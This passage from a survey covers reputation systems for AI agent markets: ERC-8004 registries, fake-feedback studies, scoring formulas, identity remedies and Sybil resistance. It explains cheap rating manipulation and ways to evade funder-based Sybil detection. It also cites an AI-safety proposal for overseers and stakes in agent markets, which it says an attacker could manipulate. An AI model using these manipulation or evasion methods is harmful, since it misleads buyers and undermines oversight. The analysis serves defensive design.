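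The tags can be misleading. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an entry from 12 June that gives an agent 83 for "accuracy". According to the attached report, the reviewer looked at the agent's registration and profile and checked that it responded. A buyer who saw only the number might assume that the agent had done accurate work for a customer.

Only the wallet that posted an entry can revoke it. A revoked entry no longer counts in the registry's averages, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a response to an entry, so the cleaner's owner could show that it had given a refund, or an analyst could mark the entry as spam.

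The contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. An earlier version of the specification also required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. That made it harder for strangers to post spam, but a dishonest agent could have withheld authorisation from a customer likely to complain. The current contracts have dropped this requirement, so a reviewer no longer needs the agent's permission, or any dealings with the agent, to rate it.

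In the validation registry, an agent's owner would ask a named validator to check a job, perhaps by re-running it. The validator would post a result from 0 to 100, which it could update later. Unlike the identity and feedback registries, the validation registry doesn't appear to have gone live. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, because its designers were still working out how to handle attested hardware. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues studied the standard's three busiest blockchains and found no live version by mid-May. The blockchain company 0G adopted the standard in June but deployed only the other two registries, according to 0G Labs (2026). A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, would let a network of validators do the checking, since a single validator could take a bribe or collude with the agent.

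### Why the standard leaves scoring to others

ERC-8004 has no official score. De Rossi and colleagues wanted outside services to calculate scores, partly because complicated calculations are expensive on a blockchain and partly to let different methods compete. They expected specialist scorers, auditors and insurers to use the data. A good argument for this approach is that buyers want different things. A buyer of weather forecasts may care most about speed, while the bicycle company cares whether its station names are right.

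The contract offers a simple average, but the reader has to supply a list of reviewers to include, a requirement meant to keep out fake reviewers. This helps buyers that already know which reviewers to trust, but not newcomers, who have no such list. The specification anticipates services that rate the reviewers themselves, but Xiong and colleagues found that these didn't yet exist.

Some services already calculate their own scores for agents. Quicknode's explorer, a website for browsing the registries, ignores revoked entries and values outside 0 to 100. It averages the rest separately for each tag that looks like a rating, counts how many different wallets posted them, and penalises feedback from wallets with little history. It also lowers an agent's reliability score when clients often revoke their feedback. This seems risky, because a rival could post ratings and revoke them to make an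 agent look unreliable.

### Turning reports into a score

A standard way to score an agent from good and bad reports is the Beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. An agent with r good reports and s bad ones gets a score of

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The score estimates the chance that the agent's next job will go well. The calculation first treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates with each report. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is its mean. This is equivalent to starting every agent with one good report and one bad one, so a new agent scores 50%, one with a single good report scores 67%, and one with ten good reports scores 92%. The plain share of good reports would be 100% after either one or ten, although ten are much better evidence.

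A reader can give recent conduct more influence by multiplying the weight of all earlier reports by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives. The total weight then never exceeds ten, so even an agent with a perfect record has a score that levels off at 11/12, or about 92%, and a run of recent failures soon lowers it.

ERC-8004's built-in average is much easier to manipulate than a score from the Beta formula, because an entry's value can be almost any number. If an agent has n entries with a mean of m, an attacker can move the mean to any target, τ, by adding one entry of (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 entries with a mean of 99.9, so one entry of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. If all 1,552 entries counted as good reports under the Beta formula, one bad report would lower the score only from 99.94% to 99.87%.

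Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this trick, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average by adding perfect ratings. An agent with nine ratings that average 80 needs nine perfect ones to reach an average of 90. Most agents have so few ratings that they need far fewer perfect ones, and on all three blockchains the median agent needed just one more to reach 90.

The Beta formula limits the effect of each report, but it doesn't distinguish real reports from fake ones. Thirty invented buyers could raise a new seller's score from 50% to 97%. The median cost of posting feedback on Base is $0.0027, so thirty fake reports would cost the seller's owner about eight cents.

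### What the first 155,000 ratings were worth

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and looked at x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
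| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with neither a payment proof nor a task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged entries are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registered agents seem to be working businesses. More than half of those on Ethereum and over a third of those on Base had no registration file at all. On BNB Smart Chain most had valid files, but many were copies of one another. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on that chain. Even the figures in the second row of the table may be too high, because the study counts any service that a valid file declares, although its abstract describes these services as live.

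More than 4,000 agents registered on Base in the month after the study ended, since the agent in Quicknode's example from 12 June was number 55,140 there. Many registrations on one account don't necessarily indicate fraud. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred almost all of them to separate wallets.

The ratings are hard to compare. On Ethereum, the middle half of entries tagged "review" ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. On Base, 730 entries listed an agent's revenue in the field that others used for a rating. Filtering by tag would separate revenue from ratings, but it wouldn't separate ratings on different scales that share a tag. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, a high score on one blockchain didn't predict the score on the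 other.

Very little of the feedback came with evidence of a purchase. Reviewers could have bought something without mentioning it, so the study also checked whether those on Base had ever made the type of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. About 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no registration file, so it is unclear what their reviewers could have hired them to do.

A rating costs little compared with the business it might influence. Among agents the study could link to x402 payments on Base, the median had received $0.70 in total, which is 259 times the cost of the typical manipulation. The amount at stake is still tiny, which may be why nobody has yet shown that fake ratings cost buyers money.

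Ratings may still partly reflect genuine activity. Using Ethereum data up to 9 June, OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations, but did not claim that one caused the other. The correlation could also arise because owners who put more effort into their agents put more effort into collecting ratings.

### How the study flagged reviewers

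A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so another account has to send it some first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same account, even across different blockchains, and flagged them as Sybil identities.

This method can wrongly flag honest reviewers. Customers who withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange may share its wallet as their first funder, even though they have nothing else in common. A company that sets up wallets for its customers could make them look connected in the same way. The study excluded smart contracts as funders but doesn't describe a similar exclusion for exchange wallets.

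The payment data contain a puzzling sign of this problem. Of the 770 entries on Base that claimed a proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among entries with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, since nobody checks it. Yet 669 of the 770 cited payments that could be found on the blockchain, nearly all of them into the escrow contract of Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. Owners may have paid their own agents or copied the details of other people's payments, but some of these reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets came from the same source.

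The method can also miss fakes if an attacker funds each wallet from a different exchange account or sends the money through a smart contract. The study found one group that the first-funder rule alone would not have caught, in which an operator had used a contract to fund 80 wallets on Base. Each wallet gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then never made another transaction.

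The behaviour of the biggest groups is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 entries, about three-quarters of all feedback there. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and on their busiest day they posted 6,295 entries. Independent customers would be very unlikely to do this. The exact percentages of flagged reviewers are less certain, especially on BNB Smart Chain, where only 76 wallets had posted any feedback.

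The purpose of the fake ratings also seems to vary. On Ethereum, removing flagged entries lowered the typical affected agent's score by 11 points, counting only agents that still had other feedback. This suggests that someone had been inflating the scores. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged entries raised scores by about nine points. On Base, the typical score barely moved, and the flagged reviewers had rated agents both with and without working profiles. Much of the activity there looks more like automated filling of the registry than a campaign to promote particular sellers.

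### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- a single test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide placeholders
- a fixed unit and range for each tag, with one tag reserved for overall ratings
- a median or trimmed mean in place of the plain mean, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- a verified payment or task behind every entry, or at least separate counts of entries with and without one
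- a cost for feedback that rises with its influence, such as a stake that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute
- a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity, and extends the ban on self-rating to wallets that share the owner's funding.

The first two should be fairly easy to adopt, and would help even if nobody cheated. A median is harder to move than a mean, but it only works while fake entries are in the minority. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, more than 90% of entries came from flagged reviewers, and one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The limits on each reviewer and funder therefore matter more than the choice of average.

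Requiring reviewers to have paid an agent would exclude people who have never bought anything, but not owners who buy from their own agents. An x402 payment on Base costs about a quarter of a cent in fees, so the requirement would raise the cost of a fake rating from about a quarter of a cent to about half a cent. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness if the money returns to the owner. Requiring reviewers to stake money would be a stronger deterrent, but few honest buyers would risk a stake to review a one-cent forecast. Grouping wallets by funder would make cheating harder until attackers learned to fund wallets from different sources. Defences that start from reviewers a buyer already trusts don't depend on catching every fake wallet.

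In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, AgentBond's developers, whose system runs on a test network, have suggested that agents lock up money before they accept work and pay it to the client if they fail. Reputation would be based on completed escrows, disputes and lost bonds. The developers overstate the protection when they say that nobody can fake these records because each is a blockchain transaction. A bond can compensate a cheated client, but an owner could still build a good record by hiring its own agent.

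Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the team behind the standard and revised their paper in response to its comments. No version of the standard with these changes seems to have appeared. In July, 0G Labs still listed ERC-8004 as a draft.

### A separate record for each kind of work

Even honest ratings can mislead if they are for a different kind of work from the task at hand. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for software tasks that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of job and records how carefully someone checked the results.

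The design has three layers. In the functional layer, clients assign tasks, agents carry them out and verifiers check the work. The reputation layer collects the results, updates the cards and uses them to make decisions. The storage layer keeps detailed evidence on ordinary or shared file systems and puts short codes computed from it on a blockchain.

Each check records the agent, the task, the method, the outcome, the time and the strength of the check. The record can also show later disputes or penalties. Checks are ranked by strength, with an expert's attempt to break the work counting for more than an automated test. The card gives more weight to recent results and stronger checks. A program called the policy engine then uses the card to decide which agent gets a job, how much data it can see, how large a stake it must deposit and how closely to check its work.

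Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a security audit of a financial program that holds $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs with a success rate of 92%, according to automated tests. It has also done ten security audits, but only automated scanners checked them. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all reviewed by experts. With a single overall score, α would probably rank higher. The policy engine excludes the debugging jobs and either ranks β higher or requires a larger stake from α. If the client applied the Beta formula only to expert-reviewed audits, β would score about 83% and α would score 50%, the same as a newcomer.

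ERC-8004's tags could separate types of work in much the same way if people used them consistently. But its feedback entries have no standard field for how strong a check was, and the validation registry, where such checks would naturally go, isn't in use.

*AgentReputation* describes a concept and reports no working system or test. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how to describe each type of check in machine-readable form or how to measure its strength. Ranking the checks by strength isn't enough to calculate a score, which also requires numerical weights, such as whether one expert review is worth two automated tests or two hundred. Whoever sets those weights could change which agents rank highest. Verifiers might also collude with agents, so Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat important checks.

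Separate cards also put new agents at a disadvantage. An agent with a long record in one type of work starts with no record in another, and may have to accept low-risk jobs or deposit a larger stake until it has proved itself. Since nobody would pay an expert to review a $4 cleaning job, the cleaner's card would probably contain little except automated checks.

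## Replaceable identities and the limits of punishment

Whitewashing, in which a cheat returns under a new name, weakens any system that punishes agents by warning others about them. The damage depends on how hard or expensive it is to get a new name and how the market treats newcomers.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation can survive when players can change names freely. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two defectors earn nothing. A player that defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave permanently and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the actions taken under each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with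 a new name.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheat would gain 1 point now and lose 2 in the next round if it was still playing, so cheating would benefit it only if α, the chance of leaving before the next round, was more than a half. This strategy fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with it.

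Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player may exploit it. A cheat that changes its name has to go through this again. Suppose α is 0.1, so players stay for ten rounds on average. A returning cheat loses 2 points if an established player exploits it. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because under its old name it could have exploited that newcomer. The average loss is 1.9 points, and the cheat has a 90% chance of staying long enough to suffer it. To deter cheating, established players therefore have to exploit newcomers about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.9 × 1.9 is roughly the 1 point gained by cheating.

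The same dues apply to honest newcomers, who on average lose about 1.05 points in their first round and later win back half of that by exploiting others. The net loss is about half a point whenever α is small. That is a trivial share of earnings for an agent that trades for a thousand rounds, but about 14% for one that stays for only four.

In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than charging newcomers dues. Any established player can cheat and return as a newcomer, so established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to cancel the gain from cheating. Transferring points from newcomers to established players creates this gap with the least waste, because established players receive part of what newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on tiny trades wastes more. Charging dues only after a round in which somebody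 cheated would help little in a large market, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and newcomers would nearly always be charged.

Human markets also impose dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and traders of playing cards who expected newcomers to send their cards first. A new data-cleaning agent might have to work before it is paid, or accept $3 for a $4 job.

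Lenders can discourage borrowers from defaulting and opening new accounts by lending newcomers very little. Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, prove that unsecured credit is possible even when accounts are free and nobody knows who owns them. Each account starts with a small credit limit that rises as it repays, and nobody lends again to an account that has defaulted. A defaulter can open another account but has to start again with a small limit.

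This works only if lenders lend less than the most a borrower would be willing to repay. If they lend that maximum, an old account becomes worth no more than a new one, and lending collapses. Competing lenders may find this restraint difficult. Schneider and Taudien also assume that finding a lender takes time, which gives borrowers a reason to keep one account. That assumption fits software poorly because an agent could approach many lenders at once under different names.

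### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

An agent with a good reputation has more to lose, but clients also trust it with more money, so it has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model both effects in *Tempting the Agent*. In their model, an agent's standing depends on its score and the depth of the record behind it, since a perfect score from three buyers attracts less business than one from 3,000. Score and depth together determine v, the value that clients entrust to the agent in each round.

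Take an agent that makes purchases with its clients' money. In each round it can do the job honestly, or take what it can and start again from a poor position. Cheating pays more than honest work in the current round if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

- θ is the share of v that the agent can keep by cheating.
- f is the fee it gives up, also as a share of v.
- κS is the stake it loses by cheating, as a share of v.
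- a is the cost of locking up each dollar of stake for one round, such as lost interest. Honest agents bear this cost and a cheat avoids it, so each staked dollar deters cheating by only 1 − a dollars.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.

The formula leaves out the cost of doing good work, which a cheat also saves, so the real temptation is somewhat stronger.

Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples mostly use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and κR = 0.05, on a scale where v is at most 1. If 1 stands for $1,000, an agent entrusted with $1,000 and no stake can steal $700. It gives up a $60 fee and pays $50 to start again, for a net gain of $590. An agent entrusted with only $50 gains $32 more by stealing than by working honestly, which doesn't cover the $50 cost of starting again. The break-even point is about $78. If a is 0.03, a 30% stake raises the break-even point to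 about $143, and removing the one-round gain from stealing at $1,000 would require a stake of about 61% of the money entrusted.

An agent that expects to keep trading also has future fees to lose. This effect is easiest to see in the limiting case where records never change through ordinary work, so an honest agent keeps its current business and a cheat stays near the bottom. If the agent handles $1,000 a round, its honest fees are worth $60/(1 − β) in total, where β is the discount factor. The results depend heavily on β:

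- If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1,200. That is more than the $700 it could steal, so it stays honest without any stake.
- If β is 0.9, the fees are worth only $600. The agent stays honest while clients entrust it with less than about $446 a round, and cheats above that.

When β is 0.9, a buyer who picks the agent with the best reputation also picks the one with the strongest reason to steal. In Gatta and colleagues' general test, temptation rises with reputation if (θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + aκS is positive and falls if it is negative. Without a stake, the expression is 0.01 when β is 0.9 and −0.025 when β is 0.95.

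Future business also makes the required stake much smaller. With β at 0.9 and a at 0.03, a stake of about 8% keeps the agent honest even at $1,000, compared with 61% under the one-round test. But in this limiting case, a cheat never recovers its old standing. If the agent could win back clients under a new name within a few rounds, it would lose less by cheating, and the stake would have to be larger.

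Deterrence also depends on how the market treats a known cheat. Gatta and colleagues compare forcing the cheat to start again under a new name with letting it keep its old name and a lower score. An agent with a good record has more reason to stay honest if cheating would force it to start again, because it would lose the depth of its record as well as its good score. A registry that averages one serious theft into 3,000 good ratings therefore loses much of its power to deter cheating.

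Even when stakes prevent cheating, they make honest business less profitable, so agents put less effort into quality. If a is greater than 1 − β, raising the stake can strengthen the temptation to cheat for agents that handle the most money, although in the limiting case it never makes an honest agent cheat. The model rules out stakes that cost more to lock up than the agent earns in fees, which would make honest work unprofitable. Paying interest on the stake would reduce all these problems. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have estimated them for a real market of agents.

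### Whether there is anyone to punish

These models assume that whoever decides to cheat also suffers for it later. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a paper presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argue that language-model agents don't fit this assumption. They compare such an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. They give four reasons:

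- An owner can replace an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory while its name stays the same.
- A change of prompt can give the same model a very different character, which can also drift during a long conversation.
- A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, don't change while it works, so a penalty teaches it nothing lasting. Its memory is usually a separate database that others can erase or falsify.
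- Copies are nearly free, so deleting a cheat doesn't stop an identical agent from starting up seconds later.

They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents. They would rather restrict in advance what agents can do, monitor them as they work, and stop them automatically when they break the rules.

The objection is strong regarding prediction. In Chen and colleagues' purchasing tests, two models from the same developer responded to repeat charges in opposite ways. An owner that switched between them to save money would immediately make its agent's old ratings misleading. A dishonest owner could also build a good record with a careful model and then run a careless one under the same name.

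The argument is weaker about punishment, because a penalty can work without affecting the software directly. If buyers stop hiring the data cleaner, its principal loses income, remembers why, and can change the model or rewrite the prompt. A penalty can also deter a model that doesn't learn from experience, as long as the model can foresee the consequences. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' donation games responded to future rewards in this way, although their weights were fixed.

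Hu and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that punishing the operator works when an identifiable person or company runs the agent. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents in long chains, until the nominal principal takes the blame for actions it neither understood nor controlled. In the extreme case, there is no principal. An owner may have abandoned the agent, another agent may have created it, or it may pay for its computing from its own wallet.

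Hu and colleagues also discuss the objection that companies have reputations despite having no bodies. They answer that shareholders, executives and employees bear a company's losses. But this argument also supports reputation for agents whose owners bear losses, so the disagreement depends on how many agents have such an owner. Hu and colleagues believe such ownership is becoming less common, but they offer no count. Calling reputation "inapplicable" seems too strong for a company's purchasing agent but about right for an agent that nobody owns.

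Many agents may fall in between, with a principal that is liable but has little control over them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI as a lasting unit with stable goals. They think the law will need both, since agents make many decisions that no human reviews. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they expect capable agents to respond to penalties directly. An agent pursuing a goal has reason to avoid a sanction that would set the goal back, whether or not it can suffer.

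Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate, which its AI managers would have reason to share only with agents they trusted, since a rogue agent could waste the assets they needed. A-corps whose managers trusted the wrong agents would run out of money.

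A reputation would suit an A-corp better than a single agent, because models could join and leave an A-corp as employees do a company. But the proposal depends on new laws, and the claim that AIs would organise themselves this way is a prediction. An owner could also close a disgraced A-corp and register another, unless the registry linked the two.

### The price of making names stick

Four remedies make an identity harder to abandon or to change unnoticed. Each has a price:

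| Remedy | Effect on a cheat | Price in openness | Price in privacy | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Every new name costs money | Excludes poor and occasional users | Little | Whoever collects the fee |
| Stake | Misconduct costs it a deposit | Excludes agents without spare capital | Little | Whoever judges misconduct |
| Verified principal | Its owner can face bans or lawsuits | Excludes owners that can't or won't prove who they are | Potentially high | Whoever checks and issues identities |
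| Recorded configuration | Buyers can see that the software has changed | Makes updates slower and more expensive | May expose trade secrets | Auditors, and sometimes chip makers |

An **entry fee** deters cheating only if it exceeds what an agent can gain by cheating under one name before other buyers find out. If the data cleaner gains $1.50 from each buyer it cheats and can cheat ten before the first complaint appears, the fee has to be more than $15, which an honest cleaner would need six jobs to earn back. If it can cheat 1,000 buyers at once, the fee has to exceed $1,500, the profit from 600 honest jobs.

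Differences in wealth make the right fee harder to set. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which rich players feel a given fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones. When α is 0.1, a fee large enough to deter the rich would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, far more than the 10 points that a lifetime of perfect cooperation is worth.

For credit, fees have a clearer advantage. Schneider and Taudien find that the amount an account can safely borrow rises linearly with the fee for opening it. If an authority collects the fees and pays them back to users, the best such scheme supports more trade than the best reputation-based scheme, even for accounts with long records, but it relies on that authority.

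A **stake** is easier on honest agents because they get it back. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose one as part of a wider plan for controlling markets of AI agents. They worry mainly that agents of limited ability could together match the full range of human abilities before anyone noticed. An agent would have to place a stake in escrow before accepting tasks with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to the victim or an insurance pool. The market could also freeze the stake and revoke the agent's credentials.

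Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make it unprofitable for cheats to create new identities, though they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit also needs an overseer to decide when it is forfeited. The overseer could mistakenly take an honest agent's deposit, or an attacker could manipulate the overseer into letting a thief keep its deposit.

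**Verifying principals** is the other main safeguard against replaceable identities in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Each agent would have a cryptographic key in a central directory, and its owner would have to prove a legal identity before the agent could enter the market. The same rule would cover agents that other agents create. This would keep out Hu and colleagues' ownerless agents, but it would also give the directory's operator power over who may trade.

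Buyers could then find out when a banned owner returned with a new agent, if the directory let them see the connection. But the same connection threatens privacy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that audit records could let others track a user's agents across services and build a detailed profile. It suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as permission to read a medical file, without revealing its identity.

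China has built a national system that tries to combine accountability with privacy. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), it was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a verified person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center knows which agents belong to a pseudonym but not whose pseudonym it is. Businesses that deal with an agent have neither piece of information, so only a legal authority that compels both agencies can identify its owner.

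Some of the authors work for bodies that run the system, but they openly acknowledge its limits. The separation depends on rules rather than mathematics, so a state that controls both agencies can identify anyone. A cheat could also register its agents through a straw principal, a real person who isn't the one responsible. The system could help a victim sue, but it seems to do less against whitewashing. One verified person can apparently link many agents, and He and colleagues don't describe any way for a buyer to learn that two agents share an owner.

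Friedman and Resnick's "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, by contrast, stop cheats from returning to a market under a new name, but leave their victims with nobody to sue. An issuer checks each person's real identity and gives them only one certificate for a particular market, where traders distrust anyone without one. A blind signature keeps the new name secret from the issuer. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The person seals the name inside, and the issuer signs the outside, which leaves a signature on the letter. As a result, not even the issuer can tell who owns a certificate.

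If the certificate covers only the market for data cleaning, a cheat can start again in translation, but if it covers everything online, it links activities that people may want to keep separate. A principal with many agents would also have to let them share one certificate and one record, or the rule would no longer stop it from starting again.

**Recording the configuration** is meant to show whether the software behind a name has changed, which the three remedies above do not show. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends continuing to check agents after registration, because they update, change their tools and switch model providers. Hu and colleagues want any change of model, prompt, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and a reset of the agent's reputation.

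Existing methods detect only some of these changes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) identifies an agent by a code computed from its program, so its proofs fail if anyone alters the program. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) points out that this misses weights and settings stored outside the program, which account for much of a language-model agent's behaviour. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a check that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions and refuses any mismatch. The check runs only once, when a request arrives, and doesn't examine the machine the agent runs on.

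A match is also weak evidence of quality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even with attested hardware, buyers need someone to audit the code. A mathematical proof can show that some code is safe, but not that the agent a buyer is dealing with is running it.

Even if every change to an agent could be detected, it would still be unclear which changes should reset its reputation. If correcting one word in a prompt wiped out years of good ratings, owners would put off security fixes. If small changes didn't reset the ratings, a dishonest owner could add one harmful line and keep them. An agent's memory may also change with every job, so resetting its reputation whenever its memory changed could prevent it from building a record. A gentler rule would keep the record and mark the date of each change. A buyer could then see that 1,000 good ratings came before a switch to a cheaper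 model, and give them less weight.

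## Sybil attacks and ratings that bound them

Fees, stakes and identity checks are meant to stop one party from running many agents. Another approach is to let anyone create as many names as they like, but design ratings so that the extra names achieve little. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls such a system "Sybil tolerant". It examines the trade-offs in building a reputation system that suits many uses, needs no trusted party and resists fake identities. Older theorems show why these aims conflict, and two designs from late 2026 are intended to get around the conflict by using agents' payments.

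### Telling strangers apart

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer can tell whether two strangers on a network are different parties. If no authority vouches for them, the computer can set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, or it can rely on strangers it has already accepted to vouch for them. The paper proves that both methods fail except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

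Suppose a market requires each new agent to solve a puzzle that a laptop can solve within a minute. An attacker with the computing power of 10,000 laptops can pass as 10,000 agents at once. If the market tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker needs only one laptop, which can solve the puzzle for each false identity in turn.

Vouching doesn't prevent Sybil attacks. If an agent accepts any newcomer that three accepted agents vouch for, an attacker with three accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes. If 3,000 honest agents test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single laptop can also show a different name to each group of three and get enough agents to vouch for 1,000 names.

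These tests would work if all agents had nearly the same resources, if everyone tested all newcomers at the same moment, and if each newcomer needed more agents to vouch for it than there were cheats in the whole system. The first condition is especially unrealistic for AI agents, since some owners have data centres and others rent a few minutes of computing.

Douceur also warns that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and a change in allocation rules could break it. A market that admits any agent with a credit card relies on banks in the same way. By October 2026, blockchain registries held more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve*, and nobody seems to know how many separate owners they have.

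### Copying the whole market

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of scoring formulas can't prevent manipulation by fake members, so a market that can't count its members can't rely on these formulas instead. The class consists of symmetric reputation functions, which depend only on the pattern of ratings or payments, so that swapping two agents' names swaps their scores. As Loiseau states the theorem in *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric function can stop agents from improving their rank by adding identities, except a trivial one that always gives everyone the same score.

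In the proof, an attacker copies the whole market. Suppose the weather seller has the best score and the data cleaner has the worst. The cleaner creates a fake agent for every real one and has the fakes rate one another as the real agents did. The record now has two identical halves. A symmetric function's scores don't depend on agents' names, so the cleaner's fake weather seller must get the same score as the real one and tie for first place.

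Copying every agent is often unnecessary. If the cleaner adds its fakes one at a time, its best position rises from last to joint first, so at least one addition must improve it. Cheng and Friedman's result therefore holds even if attackers can add only one identity, though a single fake won't help in every market.

Simple averages and counts of good reports are symmetric when they include all reviewers. The basic version of PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages, is also symmetric. Copying can also be cheap. Duplicating every rating that the ERC-8004 registry held on Base in May 2026 would cost about $330 in fees, plus the cost of registering the fake agents.

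### Starting from someone in particular

Cheng and Friedman's theorem allows functions that treat some agents differently from the start. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed an early example, EigenTrust, for file-sharing networks in 2003. Each member divides its trust among the members that have served it well, and the system designates a few members as trusted in advance.

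EigenTrust's scores describe where a random walker would spend its time. At each step, the walker jumps to one of the pre-trusted members with probability a, and otherwise follows a link from its current member, choosing links in proportion to the trust they carry. Member j's score is

t(j) = a·p(j) + (1 − a)·Σ c(i,j)·t(i),

where p(j) is the chance that a jump lands on j, c(i,j) is the share of i's trust that goes to j, and the sum runs over all members i. A copied market now scores zero, because the walker never jumps there and no real member links to it.

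Fake identities can still help an attacker that has earned some trust from honest members. Suppose a is 0.15, and 1% of the links the walker follows from honest members lead to the attacker. If the attacker has one identity and sends the walker straight back to honest members, its score is about 0.8% of the total. If it adds a second identity and the two trust only each other, the walker stays with them until its next jump, and their combined score rises to about 5.4%. Adding thousands more fakes doesn't raise it further. The attacker's total depends on a and on how much trust honest members give it. However, whoever chooses the pre-trusted members has a good deal of power.

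A personalised rating removes that central choice by starting from the agent requesting it. One version uses the maximum flow from that agent to the one it is rating, as in a credit network. Loiseau notes that extra identities can't raise an agent's own maximum-flow score but can still improve its rank. For example, if some of the trust in a rival passes through the attacker, the attacker can receive trust under one name and hold its link to the rival under another, which lowers the rival's score without changing its own. PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest path of trust from the starting agent, prevents gains in rank as well as score, but it ignores the extra evidence from multiple separate paths.

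Another drawback of personalised ratings is that two agents can reasonably score the same seller differently, which matters because cooperation through reputation is easier when agents agree about who is good.

### When a recommendation costs nothing

Ratings that start from an agent's own experience are not enough to limit Sybil attacks if a trusted agent can recommend others without giving anything up. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies agents that work for one another without payment or contracts. Each agent knows the work it has done for others and received from them, but relies on unverifiable reports for everything else. It serves the applicant with the highest score. Trust is transitive if an agent that trusts a partner also gives some trust to those the partner recommends.

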